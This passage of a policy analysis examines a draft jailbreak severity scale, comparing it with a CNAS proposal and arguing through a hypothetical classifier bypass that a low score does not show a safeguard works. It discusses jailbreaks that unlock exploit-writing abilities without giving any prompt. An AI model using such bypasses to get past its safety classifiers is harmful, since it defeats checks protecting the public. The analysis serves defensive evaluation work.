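Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach gets CJS-0. Amazon's bypass could have ended up near either, depending on whose account is right:

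| Axis | If the bypass added nothing to existing tools | If it opened up Mythos's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Moderate, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High once the press described it |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides disagreed about the first axis, so the scale could not have settled the argument on 12 June. But they could have used it to decide what to test, and an experiment like the one thezvi proposed would have been the obvious choice.

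CNAS suggests a similar scale, but wants US government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. The scale's axes are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long agent tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain it. The response would depend on the rating and could be a simple repair, identity checks or, at the most severe, cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft does not prevent the developer from being the only assessor, and a developer that wrongly scores the capability gain as zero never reaches the other three axes.

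### Why a low score doesn't show that the safeguard works

The CJS scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to repair first. A public technique that gives amateurs expert abilities should be repaired before one that takes a specialist months and produces only what a free scanner could. The NRC accepts risk assessment for this kind of decision.

Suppose a developer's specification requires its classifier to stop 95% of attempts to get working exploits. A tester finds a wording that gets them 60% of the time, but has tried it only on old vulnerabilities that every scanner detects. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Yet if an attacker uses that wording, the classifier will stop only 40% of attempts instead of the required 95%. The attacker may also get something new by using it on other vulnerabilities, which the tester hasn't tried.

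The draft also sets no deadlines for most scores. Anthropic promised to begin mitigating the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

A developer using the scale alongside an operability test would record two results for each jailbreak. For the hypothetical classifier, they would be "inoperable against this wording" and "CJS-0, so far tested only on known vulnerabilities". The low score could justify waiting a few weeks for the repair, but the developer should test the wording on harder code within days.
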